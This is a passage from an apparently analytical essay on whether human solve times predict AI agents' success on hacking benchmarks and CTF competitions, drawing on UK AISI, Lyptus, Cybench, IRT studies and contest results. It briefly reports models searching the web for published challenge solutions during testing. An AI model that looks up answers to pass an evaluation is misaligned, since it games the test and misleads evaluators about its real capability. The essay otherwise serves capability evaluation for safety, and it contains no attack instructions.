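| CVE-Bench | Flaws in real web applications | not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Memory flaws in real software | not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Some of the differences may come from the choice of tasks, since Lyptus used about half as many, and the summary's ranges may leave out extreme values. But Cybench's shortest time is now nearly twenty times as long, and its longest is a quarter of what it was. Both changes are plausible, since a champion team may need two minutes for a challenge that takes a typical professional half an hour, and a 25-hour first solve time may include a night's sleep and work on other challenges.

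Compressing the range of times in this way makes success appear to fall more steeply. For example, an agent might solve 80% of the shortest Cybench challenges and 20% of the longest. Over the range of first solve times, the slope is about 0.29 per doubling of human time, barely above the 0.25 that METR treats as a warning sign. If the same challenges are at each end of the Lyptus range, the same results give a slope of about 0.83, which would make human time look like a far stronger influence on AI success.

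The choice of human times also affects the horizons. In the passage Clark quotes, Lyptus reports 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds that these figures are for a budget of two million tokens. Opus 4.6 came out about ten months after o3, one of the models Peters tested. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, a model released when o3 was should have had a horizon of just under an hour, but Peters's estimate for the best models of that period was six minutes. The projection is rough and probably a bit high, because the newest models were above the trend line. Even so, much of the difference between six minutes and three hours seems to come from changes in the human times, tasks and test conditions,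 and only part of it from better models.

### How steadily success falls

A horizon is a single point on the fitted curve, so it doesn't show how closely the tasks follow the curve. In Peters's study, average success clearly fell between the shortest tasks and the longest, but the tasks also changed in kind as they got longer. The shortest ones asked for a command or part of one, sometimes as a four-option multiple-choice question, and a language model judged whether the answer would work. Every task longer than ten minutes was a CTF challenge in which the agent had to find a flag within 25 tool calls. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models, Peters entered a zero on every CTF challenge without running them. Those zeros are surely close to the truth, but part of the decline for these two models is therefore assumed.

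The decline could look smooth even if human time didn't matter within any one kind of task. Say an agent gets 95% of terminal commands right and solves 70% of beginner CTF challenges, 40% of professional ones and 20% of the tasks with real software flaws, regardless of how long each task takes people. Since these groups are roughly in order of human time, a curve fitted to all the tasks would still fall steadily and give a believable horizon. But it wouldn't help predict whether the agent was more likely to solve a professional challenge that takes people one hour or one that takes them five.

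To rule this out, an evaluator can fit human time within each benchmark, or include the family effects described in the last section. The two benchmarks of real software flaws wouldn't contribute much to such a test, because the times in each span only about one doubling, according to the summary of the Lyptus study. METR found that researchers' estimates of how long software tasks take are often off by more than that. The professionals' estimates may be better, but they would have to be very accurate to put these tasks in the right order.

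The long end of Peters's curve also depends on few results. At most 90 of the 552 tasks could take a person longer than ten minutes, and each model tried each task once. Oddly, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a slightly longer horizon than the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious grading errors and concluded that o4-mini had solved a few extra tasks, most likely by luck.

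Evidence from software work suggests that the decline may not be steady either. Using data from 26 AI models and 228 of METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also made better predictions on held-out results.

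Hacking tasks may not have a flat stretch in the same place. If they do, Peters's six-minute horizon falls inside it, and a few lucky solves could move the horizon a long way. That might help explain why o4-mini came first, and it would be another reason to treat the six-minute figure as rough.

Limits on each attempt probably also make success fall faster as human solve time rises. UK AISI acknowledges that its token cap and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, the newest models it tested succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. If tasks that take humans longer also tend to use more tokens, some of the decline reflects agents running out of tokens on problems they could have solved.

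### Tasks that break the pattern

UK AISI, which relies on time horizons, calls them inexact predictors of performance. It says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard, but it doesn't name these tasks or say how many there are.

AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-tier tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. In May, AISI reported that the model had solved all six of the tasks that take people eight hours or more, on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens. Most of the expert-tier failures were therefore probably on tasks that take people less time. The two results aren't directly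 comparable, because AISI had received a newer and stronger version of the model by May. But the smaller token budget should have made the long tasks harder, so ranking tasks by human time probably gives a different order of difficulty than ranking them by skill tier.

Peters suggested that one reason horizons were ten times shorter for hacking than for software work may be that hacking often requires long exploration with little feedback. One wrong step can make an exploit fail without any sign of what went wrong, while programmers usually get more chances to debug. This would make hacking tasks with little feedback harder for agents than their human times suggest, but Peters didn't test the idea by comparing hacking tasks that give more and less feedback.

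Some tasks are slow for people but easy for agents because the agents have seen the answer. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the challenges were in the models' training data. Before restricting the models' network access, Peters also caught them several times searching the web for published solutions. A challenge that kept a competition team busy all day may take a model only a few minutes if it can recall a published solution. Both results are accurate, but they describe different tasks, because the model only had to recall a solution that the team had to find.

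Faulty tasks can produce the opposite error. Peters found many configuration mistakes in the test setup and some benchmark tasks that were unsolvable as they stood. If an evaluator didn't notice that a task was unsolvable, and its listed human time was five minutes, it would look like an extreme case of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI.

Wrong time estimates are probably a more common problem. If a task estimated at one hour really takes 15 minutes, the agent with a one-hour horizon in the last section's example has a 77% chance of success instead of 50%. If it takes four hours, the chance is 23%. Two tasks with errors in opposite directions could easily appear in the wrong order, and timing people on both would correct the order.

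Many of these errors cancel out over dozens of tasks, so suites with estimated times can still show that success falls with human time on average, as long as the estimates aren't all wrong in the same direction. With a single task, nothing cancels the error. UK AISI has timed experts on over a third of its tasks (at least 32, if its horizons use all 95), and those would be the best tasks in its suite to check for real reversals.

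### Six tasks at the long end

The longest task in UK AISI's suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the token cap. For these models, human solve time no longer separated the harder long tasks from the easier ones. Like the row of zeros in Cybench's first test, perfect scores don't show how the tasks rank in difficulty.

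Six tasks are also too few to show how often Mythos Preview would succeed on long tasks. If it could solve only 70% of all eight-hour hacking tasks, it would still have about a 12% chance of solving six chosen at random. Repeating each attempt doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is about which tasks are in the sample. UK AISI also notes that a larger set might include long tasks that AI finds harder or easier than these. It estimates its margins of error by recalculating the horizon on 1,000 random resamples of its tasks and runs. The upper limits for the two models are very high because there are almost no failures among the longest tasks, and so little evidence of where success would start to drop.

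The Lyptus suite hit the same ceiling. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an attendee's account of a July 2026 meeting, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the Lyptus tasks, with a horizon of 5.1 hours. Retries with larger budgets raised these figures to 92.4% and more than 12 hours, the longest horizon the data could reliably support. About 22 of the 291 tasks remained unsolved. If human solve time predicts AI success well, most of these should be among the tasks that take humans longest. This would be a simple test of the whole method, but it would require careful human times for the unsolved tasks and checking those tasks for faults.

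Harder tasks would solve the ceiling problem, but timing people on them is expensive, and estimates for very long tasks are uncertain. UK AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. In a paper on these ranges, UK AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its April report on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours for its 32-step corporate network range. The difference is about half a doubling, which is small by the standards of this field but proportionally similar to the difference between an eight-hour task and an 11-hour one. UK AISI leaves the ranges out of its horizon estimates because it has only two of them.

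UK AISI recognizes that it has few human timings for its six longest tasks and that other experts might have been faster or slower. It still keeps human baselines for their objectivity and as a measure of autonomy. Both reasons could hold even if human time didn't predict success on each task.

The argument that human solve time is an objective measure is strong for the tasks on which the institute has timed people. For most of the suite, however, the human time is an expert's judgment of difficulty, much like a skill tier but expressed in hours.

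## AI difficulty inferred from results and compared with human times

AI agents' results can be used to check human times without relying on anyone's judgment of difficulty. If human time is a good guide to AI success, tasks that are harder for AI should also take people longer. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this on software tasks with a method they call BRIDGE, then used the result to predict first solve times on Cybench.

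### From passes and failures to hours

Liu and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred AI systems on five benchmarks: METR's software suite, SWE-bench Verified (500 real bug fixes), Cybench, and one benchmark each for machine learning and professional work. No system had tried every task, and only 51% of the system-task pairs had a result. Where METR had run a model several times on a task, Liu and colleagues counted a pass if at least half the runs succeeded. They then fitted a two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model to the results.

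METR's 170 tasks also have human times, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line from AI difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so the line predicts almost two hours for a task three units harder than a typical 10-minute task. The line has an R² of 0.81. The difficulties were estimated without the human times, so the method did not guarantee this agreement.

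Their argument for a straight line rests on two trends. If AI ability on the log-odds scale rises at a constant rate over the years, and METR's time horizon doubles at regular intervals, then ability rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it should also rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. This argument supports a straight line on average, but individual tasks could lie far from it.

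METR's tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. If these times are spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of about two doublings, or a factor of four.

The discriminations also suggest that a model's success rate falls more sharply with AI difficulty than with human time. Liu and colleagues give METR's tasks a discrimination of 3.92, presumably an average. On their line, a model would then solve about 96% of tasks one doubling easier than its limit and 4% of tasks one doubling harder. With METR's usual slope against human time, the figures are 65% and 35%. Counting only the majority result of repeated runs exaggerates this difference, but much of it probably arises because tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for AI.

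Annotators had sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The predicted times rose from each range to the next. This is evidence that the conversion works on a software benchmark that wasn't used to set it, although the ranges are coarse.

### Thirteen Cybench challenges

The security test is much smaller. Liu and colleagues had Cybench results for nine models, eight of them from OpenAI, and kept only the 13 of 40 challenges that at least one model had solved. Their predictions for these had an R² of 0.45, and 12 of the 13 fell between half and double the recorded first solve time.

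The two figures sound inconsistent, but they compare the errors with different things. The 92.3% depends only on the size of each error. R² compares the squared errors with those from guessing the average for every challenge, so it falls when the challenges take people similar amounts of time. (R² in this sense isn't a squared correlation. It can be negative, as it is for some of the rival methods that Liu and colleagues tried.)

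For example, suppose 12 predictions are wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the thirteenth by a factor of four. If R² is measured on the logarithm of time, an R² of 0.45 means that the real times have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 doublings. Guessing one mid-range time for every challenge would then put eight or nine of the 13 guesses within a factor of two of the real time. Across the full range of Cybench, errors of the same size would give an R² of about 0.9. The 92.3% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 0.45 may be low partly because the times cover a narrow range.

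The predictions were also oddly close. On the software tasks used to fit the line, the typical error was probably around a factor of four, which would put only about five of 13 predictions within a factor of two. Even METR's timings of individual people are less consistent than that. A narrow range of times may explain some of the apparent accuracy, and luck some of the rest. With 13 challenges, a 95% confidence interval for the share of predictions within a factor of two runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

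#### The 27 missing challenges

Liu and colleagues had a sound statistical reason for dropping the challenges that no model solved, but those challenges could include some of the largest mismatches between human time and AI difficulty. For example, the comparison would leave out a challenge that a team solved in four minutes and all nine models failed, even though human time was a bad guide to AI success on it.

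Dropping challenges could also have made human time look like a worse predictor. Some of the 27 probably took people many hours, and human time would predict that the models fail on those. Putting them back would widen the range of human times and might raise R². The net effect is unknown, but an analyst could learn more without an exact difficulty for each challenge, by converting the strongest model's ability into human time and counting how many of the unsolved challenges had first solve times well below it.

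The test conditions affect which challenges are missing. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 steps per attempt on Cybench, compared with up to 1,000 on the other benchmarks they ran themselves, so a challenge that needs 20 simple steps would look very hard. If such challenges also take people longer, the limit would strengthen the relationship between human time and AI difficulty for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. They also acknowledge that some models may have refused requests because of security restrictions, which would make a challenge look harder than it is.

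#### A weak link between the scales

Converting Cybench difficulties into hours requires a common scale for Cybench and METR's software tasks. Only one of the nine models with Cybench results, an early version of GPT-4o, also had results on METR's tasks. The other links between the two sets of tasks are benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, that had results for both models tested on Cybench and models tested by METR. If newer models had improved more at fixing bugs than at hacking, the method would overestimate their hacking ability and therefore the difficulty of the challenges they failed.

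The human times also differ in kind, since METR's come from people with relevant expertise and Cybench's come from the fastest team to solve each challenge. A conversion learned from ordinary professionals' times should therefore predict longer times than Cybench's, but the predictions matched Cybench's closely. If an ordinary professional needs five times as long as the fastest team, the 13 challenges were easier for AI than software tasks that take a professional equally long. The match could also be a coincidence. Lyptus Research's times for its selection of Cybench challenges start at 37 minutes, and many predictions that fit the fastest teams' times would be much too short compared with times like those.

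The same problem may make one of the rival methods look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues asked two language models to estimate human times for the Cybench challenges. The estimates put the challenges in roughly the right order but were consistently too long when scored against first solves by teams. The prompt had asked about an experienced competitor working alone, so the estimates should have been longer than the team times.

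The other rival method used each task's average success rate across the models that had tried it, and its predicted times were far too short. The models tested on Cybench were mostly recent, while METR's results go back to GPT-2, so a Cybench task is harder than a METR task with the same success rate. IRT corrects for this by estimating each model's ability, which is a good reason to use it even if the comparison with human time is inconclusive.

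The Cybench result is encouraging but weak. Human time and AI difficulty seem to be related among the challenges that these models could solve in 15 steps, but the evidence doesn't cover the other two-thirds of the benchmark.

### Where software tasks stop getting harder

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, made a more detailed comparison for software and found that AI difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. METR had typically recorded about four human attempts per task and averaged the successful times on a logarithmic scale, but for 29% of the tasks it had used an expert's estimate instead.

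On the flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, a 15-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 4-minute one. To check whether this bend was real, they held out about a fifth of METR's 79 task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, broadly the GPT-4 generation, and for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. For the strongest AIs, the curve and the line gave nearly the same predictions.

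The bend would therefore barely change an estimate of what the latest agents can do. It matters more for comparing progress at different times, or for judging a weaker agent on tasks that take humans around ten minutes. Tasks in that range varied a lot in how difficult they were for AI, but human time explained little of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that this variation may be hard to predict, or that nobody has found the right predictor.

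Nguyen and Fithian also found that a time horizon can look sensible even where human time is a poor predictor of AI success. They took each AI's ability from their IRT model, before converting it to human time, and rescaled it to METR's units. The results matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method seems to measure general ability on the whole suite very well, even though its conversion to minutes is wrong in places. A smooth trend in hacking horizons could likewise reflect a real increase in ability even if some of the human times behind it were poor predictors of AI success.

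#### Repeated runs that agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, a pattern the average can obscure.

An agent could average 50% on a set of tasks because each run is like a coin toss, or because it always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest. In the first case, six runs on one task would all have the same result about 3% of the time. In the second, they always would. A better measure of difficulty would help an evaluator identify which tasks the agent could solve in the second case, but not in the first.

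Giving each task its own AI difficulty explains some of this agreement. Nguyen and Fithian still had to allow for correlation between repeated runs by the same AI on the same task, because ability and difficulty didn't fully describe the results. Some AIs seem to be reliably good or bad at particular tasks for reasons that a single difficulty number doesn't capture.

Their evidence comes only from software, but the 2024 test of o1 on Cybench suggests something similar for security. o1 had ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and never solved 22 of them. About 78% of its attempts at the other 18 succeeded. Many of the consistent failures were probably on challenges that took people a long time, so this result alone isn't evidence that human time is a poor predictor.

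One pair of cryptography challenges is harder to explain. The first team to solve Permuted took longer than the first team to solve SLCG, but o1 succeeded on all ten attempts at Permuted and failed all ten at SLCG. If success can only fall as human time rises, o1's chance on Permuted was no higher than its chance on SLCG. Even in the most favorable case, a 50% chance on both, independent attempts would produce this result about once in a million times. Cybench has 780 possible pairs of challenges, which makes a result this striking more likely to turn up somewhere by chance, but still very unlikely. Luck from run to run therefore can't explain the result, though a misleading first solve time or a fault in the setup could.

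### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

If human solve time leaves large differences unexplained, other features of a task might predict AI success better. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested such features on four coding benchmarks, none devoted to security. They had language models rate each task on features such as the specialized knowledge required, the complexity of debugging, and how hard it is to check a solution. They also used an embedding, which is a model's internal representation of the task text and reference solution. They did not include human solve time as a feature.

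Ge and colleagues measured their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, predictions from their combined features scored 0.841. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718, and an IRT model that used task difficulties fitted to the actual results scored 0.945. The features therefore closed just over half the gap between the baseline and the IRT model. On the other three benchmarks, they closed roughly 30% to 40% of it.

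Adding information beyond the task description often raised the score for the model-rated features. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 0.786 with the description alone to 0.845 with the code, tests and reference solution added. On a benchmark about making software faster, leaving out the solution lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.728. On terminal tasks, none of these additions made much difference. So a task's description may not be enough to judge how hard the task is for an agent, and the other information needed varies between benchmarks.

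Some of these features, such as the complexity of debugging, probably also affect how long a person takes. Human time might therefore add little to the predictions, or it might capture something the features miss. Adding human time to the list and checking the predictions on new tasks would show which. The list would also need some changes for security tasks. A CTF solution is always easy to check because the flag is right or wrong, but the solver may get almost no feedback before finding it. Rating that earlier feedback would help test Peters's suggestion that a lack of it makes hacking hard for agents.

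In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (August 2026), Krsteski and Meyer used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in a wider set of 17 benchmarks that included Cybench. They estimated AI difficulty with a Rasch model, then tried to predict each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark, using only information available before any agent ran. One of their measures was entropy, meaning how uncertain a small language model is about each next word as it reads a larger model's reasoning about the task.

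| Information used | Rank correlation, new tasks from familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features, including entropy from five models | 0.40 | 0.23 |

These correlations are modest, and they fall sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks. An evaluator with a new set of hacking challenges and no results from agents couldn't rely on these correlations to rank the challenges. Krsteski and Meyer also show why AUC can be misleadingly high. Assigning the same difficulty to every task scored 0.715 on their data because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones.

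Human time wasn't one of their features either, but they separately compared it with fitted AI difficulty for 1,676 tasks that had human times. The rank correlation was 0.42 across the pooled tasks. When they held out one benchmark at a time, it averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between benchmarks. They predicted human time from difficulty alone using a rising straight line, which keeps the tasks in the same order, so the 0.46 should be close to the typical correlation within a single benchmark. In their other tests, predictions with a rank correlation of about 0.45 put 68% of task pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

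This relationship is much weaker than the one on METR's suite, where R² was 0.81. METR's wide range of task lengths probably explains much of the difference, and the human times in the larger collection may be less consistent. But Krsteski and Meyer's test is closer than METR's is to the situation of an evaluator choosing between two tasks in one benchmark. They give no separate figure for Cybench, and benchmarks vary too much to assume that security is typical.

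Comparing predicted and actual difficulty can also help find faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two SWE-bench Verified tasks that an OpenAI audit had already discussed. One lacked necessary information in its prompt and was much harder for agents than predicted from its features. The other showed signs that models had seen the answer, and it was easier than predicted. Two known cases don't establish how well the method would find new ones, but in hacking challenges the comparison could help distinguish a real difference between people and AI from the effects of a broken server or a published solution.

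### Security tasks with fitted difficulties

Other researchers have since fitted IRT models to larger sets of security tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, reports a Rasch model fitted to 250 tasks, which 11 agents each attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the strongest group of agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42% for the weakest. Even the strongest agent had a predicted success rate below 50% on 66 of the tasks.

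That spread makes *CWE-bench* far more informative about current agents than Cybench, where the best models solve nearly every task. But the difficulty estimates come only from the agents' results, so they aren't tied to human hours. Timing people on even a few dozen of the 250 tasks, chosen from across the range of AI difficulty, would give a better test of whether human time predicts AI success than the 13 Cybench challenges do. That test would still cover only defense, and the result could differ for attacks.

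*SecProbe* (2026) uses a two-parameter model to choose informative tasks for coding agents that work on security vulnerabilities. It compares this model with a simpler Rasch model and with one that lets each agent have strengths in specific programming languages and kinds of vulnerability. The ranking of agents and the choice of tasks stayed fairly stable across all three, which suggests that a single ability score is good enough for ranking agents on these tasks. The result is weaker evidence about individual tasks, because an agent's strengths and weaknesses can change which tasks it solves but cancel out in its overall rank.

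Stanford AIMS Lab provides results for each of eight models on all 40 Cybench challenges. Each result is the fraction of a challenge's subtasks that the model solved, so the data may show differences between challenges where no model found the flag. Analyzing these fractions would require a version of item response theory that allows partial credit, and eight models would still be too few for precise estimates of difficulty.

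#### What a security version would need

The main obstacle to repeating Nguyen and Fithian's analysis on hacking tasks would be getting the data. They had 228 tasks in 79 families, with several timed attempts by people at most tasks and repeated runs by many AIs. The statistics would be easier, because they found that estimating AI difficulty with a Rasch model and then fitting a curve between difficulty and human time did nearly as well as their full models.

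Lyptus Research has enough tasks, with 291, but many of the human times are probably adjusted estimates. If professionals made four attempts at each of 228 hacking tasks, and the average attempt took an hour, they would need more than 900 hours. The hardest tasks would require additional work because many attempts would fail.

The agents would have to range from weak to strong, so that most tasks had both successes and failures. They would also need the same tools and a budget large enough that the step limit didn't decide the outcome. When testing predictions, the researchers should hold out whole families of related challenges, as METR does for software.

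## Competitions in which people and agents attempted the same challenges

Live competitions supply some of the data needed for such a test. People and agents attempt the same new challenges before anyone has published solutions, and the leaderboard shows how many teams failed to solve each one. Most published comparisons therefore use human solve rates instead of solve times. Challenges that few teams solve usually also take those teams longer, but the solve rate includes the teams that failed, which an average solve time leaves out.

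Most of these competitions took place in 2025, so their solve rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest cyber range that UK AISI has built. But the 2025 agents solved some challenges and failed others, so their results can still show whether people and agents had trouble with the same ones.

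### A campus contest, challenge by challenge

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* gives the most detailed comparison. It describes a 24-hour contest at a university with 17 new challenges: nine easy, six medium and two hard. Ninety-five people took part, and the published percentages imply that they formed 43 teams. Twelve agents attempted the same challenges, each combining one of four scaffolds with one of three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with spending capped at between $1 and $20 per attempt. The best agent, a proprietary scaffold running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and would have finished second among the human teams.

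Overall, the order of difficulty in the study was quite similar for people and agents. The rank correlation between the share of human teams and the share of agents that solved each challenge is about 0.87. Five of the challenges were solved by no agent and by at most one of the 43 human teams each. Among the other 12, the correlation is about 0.67. The study concludes that challenges that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for agents, which is true of some individual challenges.

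The table averages the solve rates of the challenges in each category.

| Category | Challenges | Human teams | Agents | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 points |
| Forensics | 4 | 32.6% | 43.8% | 11.2 points |
| Web | 2 | 7.0% | 20.8% | 13.9 points |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20.2% | 16.7% | −3.5 points |
| Other | 5 | 17.2% | 28.3% | 11.1 points |

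The study reports larger differences, including a 10.47-point deficit for agents in reverse engineering, because it adds up the gaps on all the challenges in a category. The average gap on the three reverse engineering challenges was only 3.5 points. The 12 agents had 36 chances to solve one of these challenges, and two more successes would have put them ahead.

Agents and people both had their highest solve rates in cryptography, so the agents' advantage there was small. Agents had their largest advantage in web challenges, which the study lists among the tasks that agents struggled with, because people struggled with them even more. An evaluator looking for gaps between human and agent difficulty needs the comparison with people, because an agent's low success rate in a category may only mean that the category is hard for everyone.

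In the clearest reversal, 63% of human teams and 33% of agents solved a cryptography challenge, while 44% of human teams and 92% of agents solved one that the study describes only as "logic-level". The logic challenge came from a mixed group covering coding, hardware and research in public sources. The study reports a gap of 51 points for it, but its own rates are 47.5 points apart. The cryptography challenge was easier than the logic challenge for people and much harder for agents, so no single difficulty value per challenge can describe both people and agents.

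#### Why the agents failed where people succeeded

The study's explanation is that agents do best when they can solve a challenge by writing and running code. Cryptography challenges usually allow this, since the solver reads a few files and writes a script. Many forensics challenges call for a repeatable series of simple steps, which an agent can complete much faster than a person. Challenges in the mixed group, which includes the logic challenge, can often be split into structured subtasks. Reverse engineering tends to require several complex tools and many interdependent steps, and web challenges require the solver to keep interacting with a live server.

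This fits the averages reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why agents did so much worse than people on that one cryptography challenge. Only four agents solved it, and all four also solved the other two challenges in the category. Three of them ran Sonnet 4.5. The challenge seems to have separated strong agents from weak ones more sharply than it separated strong human teams from weak ones.

Some failures had more to do with the setup. In one reverse engineering challenge, the solver had to examine a program that opened a graphical window, but the proprietary agent's sandbox had no display. The agent used up its budget trying to run the program. It found the flag after a person told it to examine the code instead, gave it a file that the firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. Another scaffold couldn't hold an interactive session with a website, so it failed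 both web challenges with every model. Other failures look more like weaknesses in the agents themselves. On a fairly easy coding challenge based on a story, Claude Code misunderstood the problem and kept rewriting the same wrong solution until it ran out of time.

The agents behind this average also differed widely. With Sonnet 4.5, the two best scaffolds each solved two of the three reverse engineering challenges, while Haiku 3.5 solved none with any scaffold. Reverse engineering was therefore a weakness of the average agent in this study, and that average would change without Haiku. Comparing the best agents with the best human teams would be fairer.

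Forty-one of the contestants could use an AI assistant that offered the same three Claude models the agents used, and they often gave it a whole challenge to solve. Some of the agreement between people and agents may therefore come from their use of the same models.

A student competition from 2025 had a similar pattern. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 teams that guided an AI model by hand with two that ran autonomous agents and three that mixed the methods. In cryptography, the average solve rate was 38% for the hand-guided teams and 63% for the agents. In reverse engineering, it was 12% for the hand-guided teams, 0% for the agents and 44% for the mixed teams. But the agents' 0% is based on only six results, from two teams and three challenges. Agents with the hand-guided teams' 12% solve rate would fail all six nearly half the time.

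### Palisade's two competitions

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov organised AI tracks at two Hack The Box competitions. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, all solvable on contestants' own computers. Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that agents would solve about half, but they badly underestimated the agents. Four of the seven solved 19 challenges, and the others solved 18, 14 and 14. Overall, 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one challenge.

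Scores this high show little about which challenges were harder for AI, except for the one that no AI team solved. Only about 14% of human teams solved that challenge, the lowest rate of the 20, according to Anthropic, which entered Claude in the event. If human and AI difficulty were unrelated, the chance of the same challenge being hardest for both would be one in 20. The best agents also solved nearly everything in a set that included reverse engineering, which casts some doubt on the idea that agents are generally weak at it.

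The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, started five days after the first ended and had 62 challenges of more varied kinds. The best agent solved 20. Three agents run by Palisade solved five, three and two. The one that solved five was based on Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first event.

Petrov and Volkov attribute much of this drop to the scaffold, which could not interact with external machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required that, which would account for about 41 of the Claude Code agent's 57 failures. But the agent solved at most five of the roughly 21 other challenges (about 24%), compared with 95% the week before, so the scaffold can't account for the whole drop. Those other challenges may have been harder, or of kinds that the agent handled badly.

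The score of 20 by the best agent, Alias Robotics' CAI, is also hard to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they stopped it after three hours, although the competition lasted several days. The leaderboard doesn't show whether CAI failed a challenge or never reached it. Counting both as failures would make the late challenges look harder for AI than they were.

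#### What the one-hour horizon depends on

Petrov and Volkov's one-hour horizon comes from the Cyber Apocalypse results. Their main chart treats the top 1% of human teams as the experts, which shortens the horizon because stronger teams are faster. For example, if agents solve half of a group of challenges that take the median top team 30 minutes and the median team overall two hours, their horizon is 30 minutes measured against the top teams and two hours measured against all teams.

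Counting more teams as experts can also narrow the gap in human solve time between easy and hard challenges. Nearly every team has a time for the easy challenges, so including weaker teams raises the median there. Only strong teams have a time for the hardest challenges, so the median there hardly changes. As a result, the agents' success appears to fall more steeply as human time increases. The paper's estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude, but that range could include both half an hour and two hours.

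A challenge from a later event shows how much human solve time can depend on whether it is measured by the first solve or the median. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three competitions for expert teams. In one of them, 32 of 368 active teams solved a cryptography challenge that took GPT-5 Pro 35 minutes. The fastest team took 25 minutes and the median was 5 hours 52 minutes, so the model was a little slower than the fastest team but ten times as fast as the median. The two human times are almost four doublings apart, a larger difference than the difficulty gaps in the earlier worked example.

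Much of the difference in solve times is probably time when people weren't working on the challenge, because Reworr and colleagues measured human times from when it was published. They also chose this challenge because it was one of the hardest that GPT-5 solved. Such examples can show that a model is fast on a task that most teams can't solve, but an evaluator would also need to look at the challenges GPT-5 failed to estimate how often difficulty for people wrongly predicts difficulty for AI.

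### When more time doesn't help

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025 and found that it usually struggled on the same tasks as the other competitors. At PlaidCTF, an expert-level event, Claude solved no challenges, and neither did about 70% of the teams. An evaluator would hope for this broad agreement, but Anthropic gives solve rates for few individual challenges.

In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. It fell from fourth place to 39th as human teams kept solving challenges. For most challenges, Claude either found a solution quickly or never did. If this is typical, human solve time can be useful for predicting whether an agent will succeed but poor for predicting how long the agent will take. This pattern would also explain why agents can lead a competition in its first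 hours without solving anything very hard.

CAI's results in an industrial security competition in October 2025 also suggest that people and agents find the same tasks hardest. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of 34 challenges in a field of more than 1,000 teams. One of the two it missed went unsolved, and only the top three human teams solved the other. Two human teams solved the same 32 challenges as CAI. However, CAI had some human guidance and used every available hint, and its operators stopped it halfway through the 48-hour competition.

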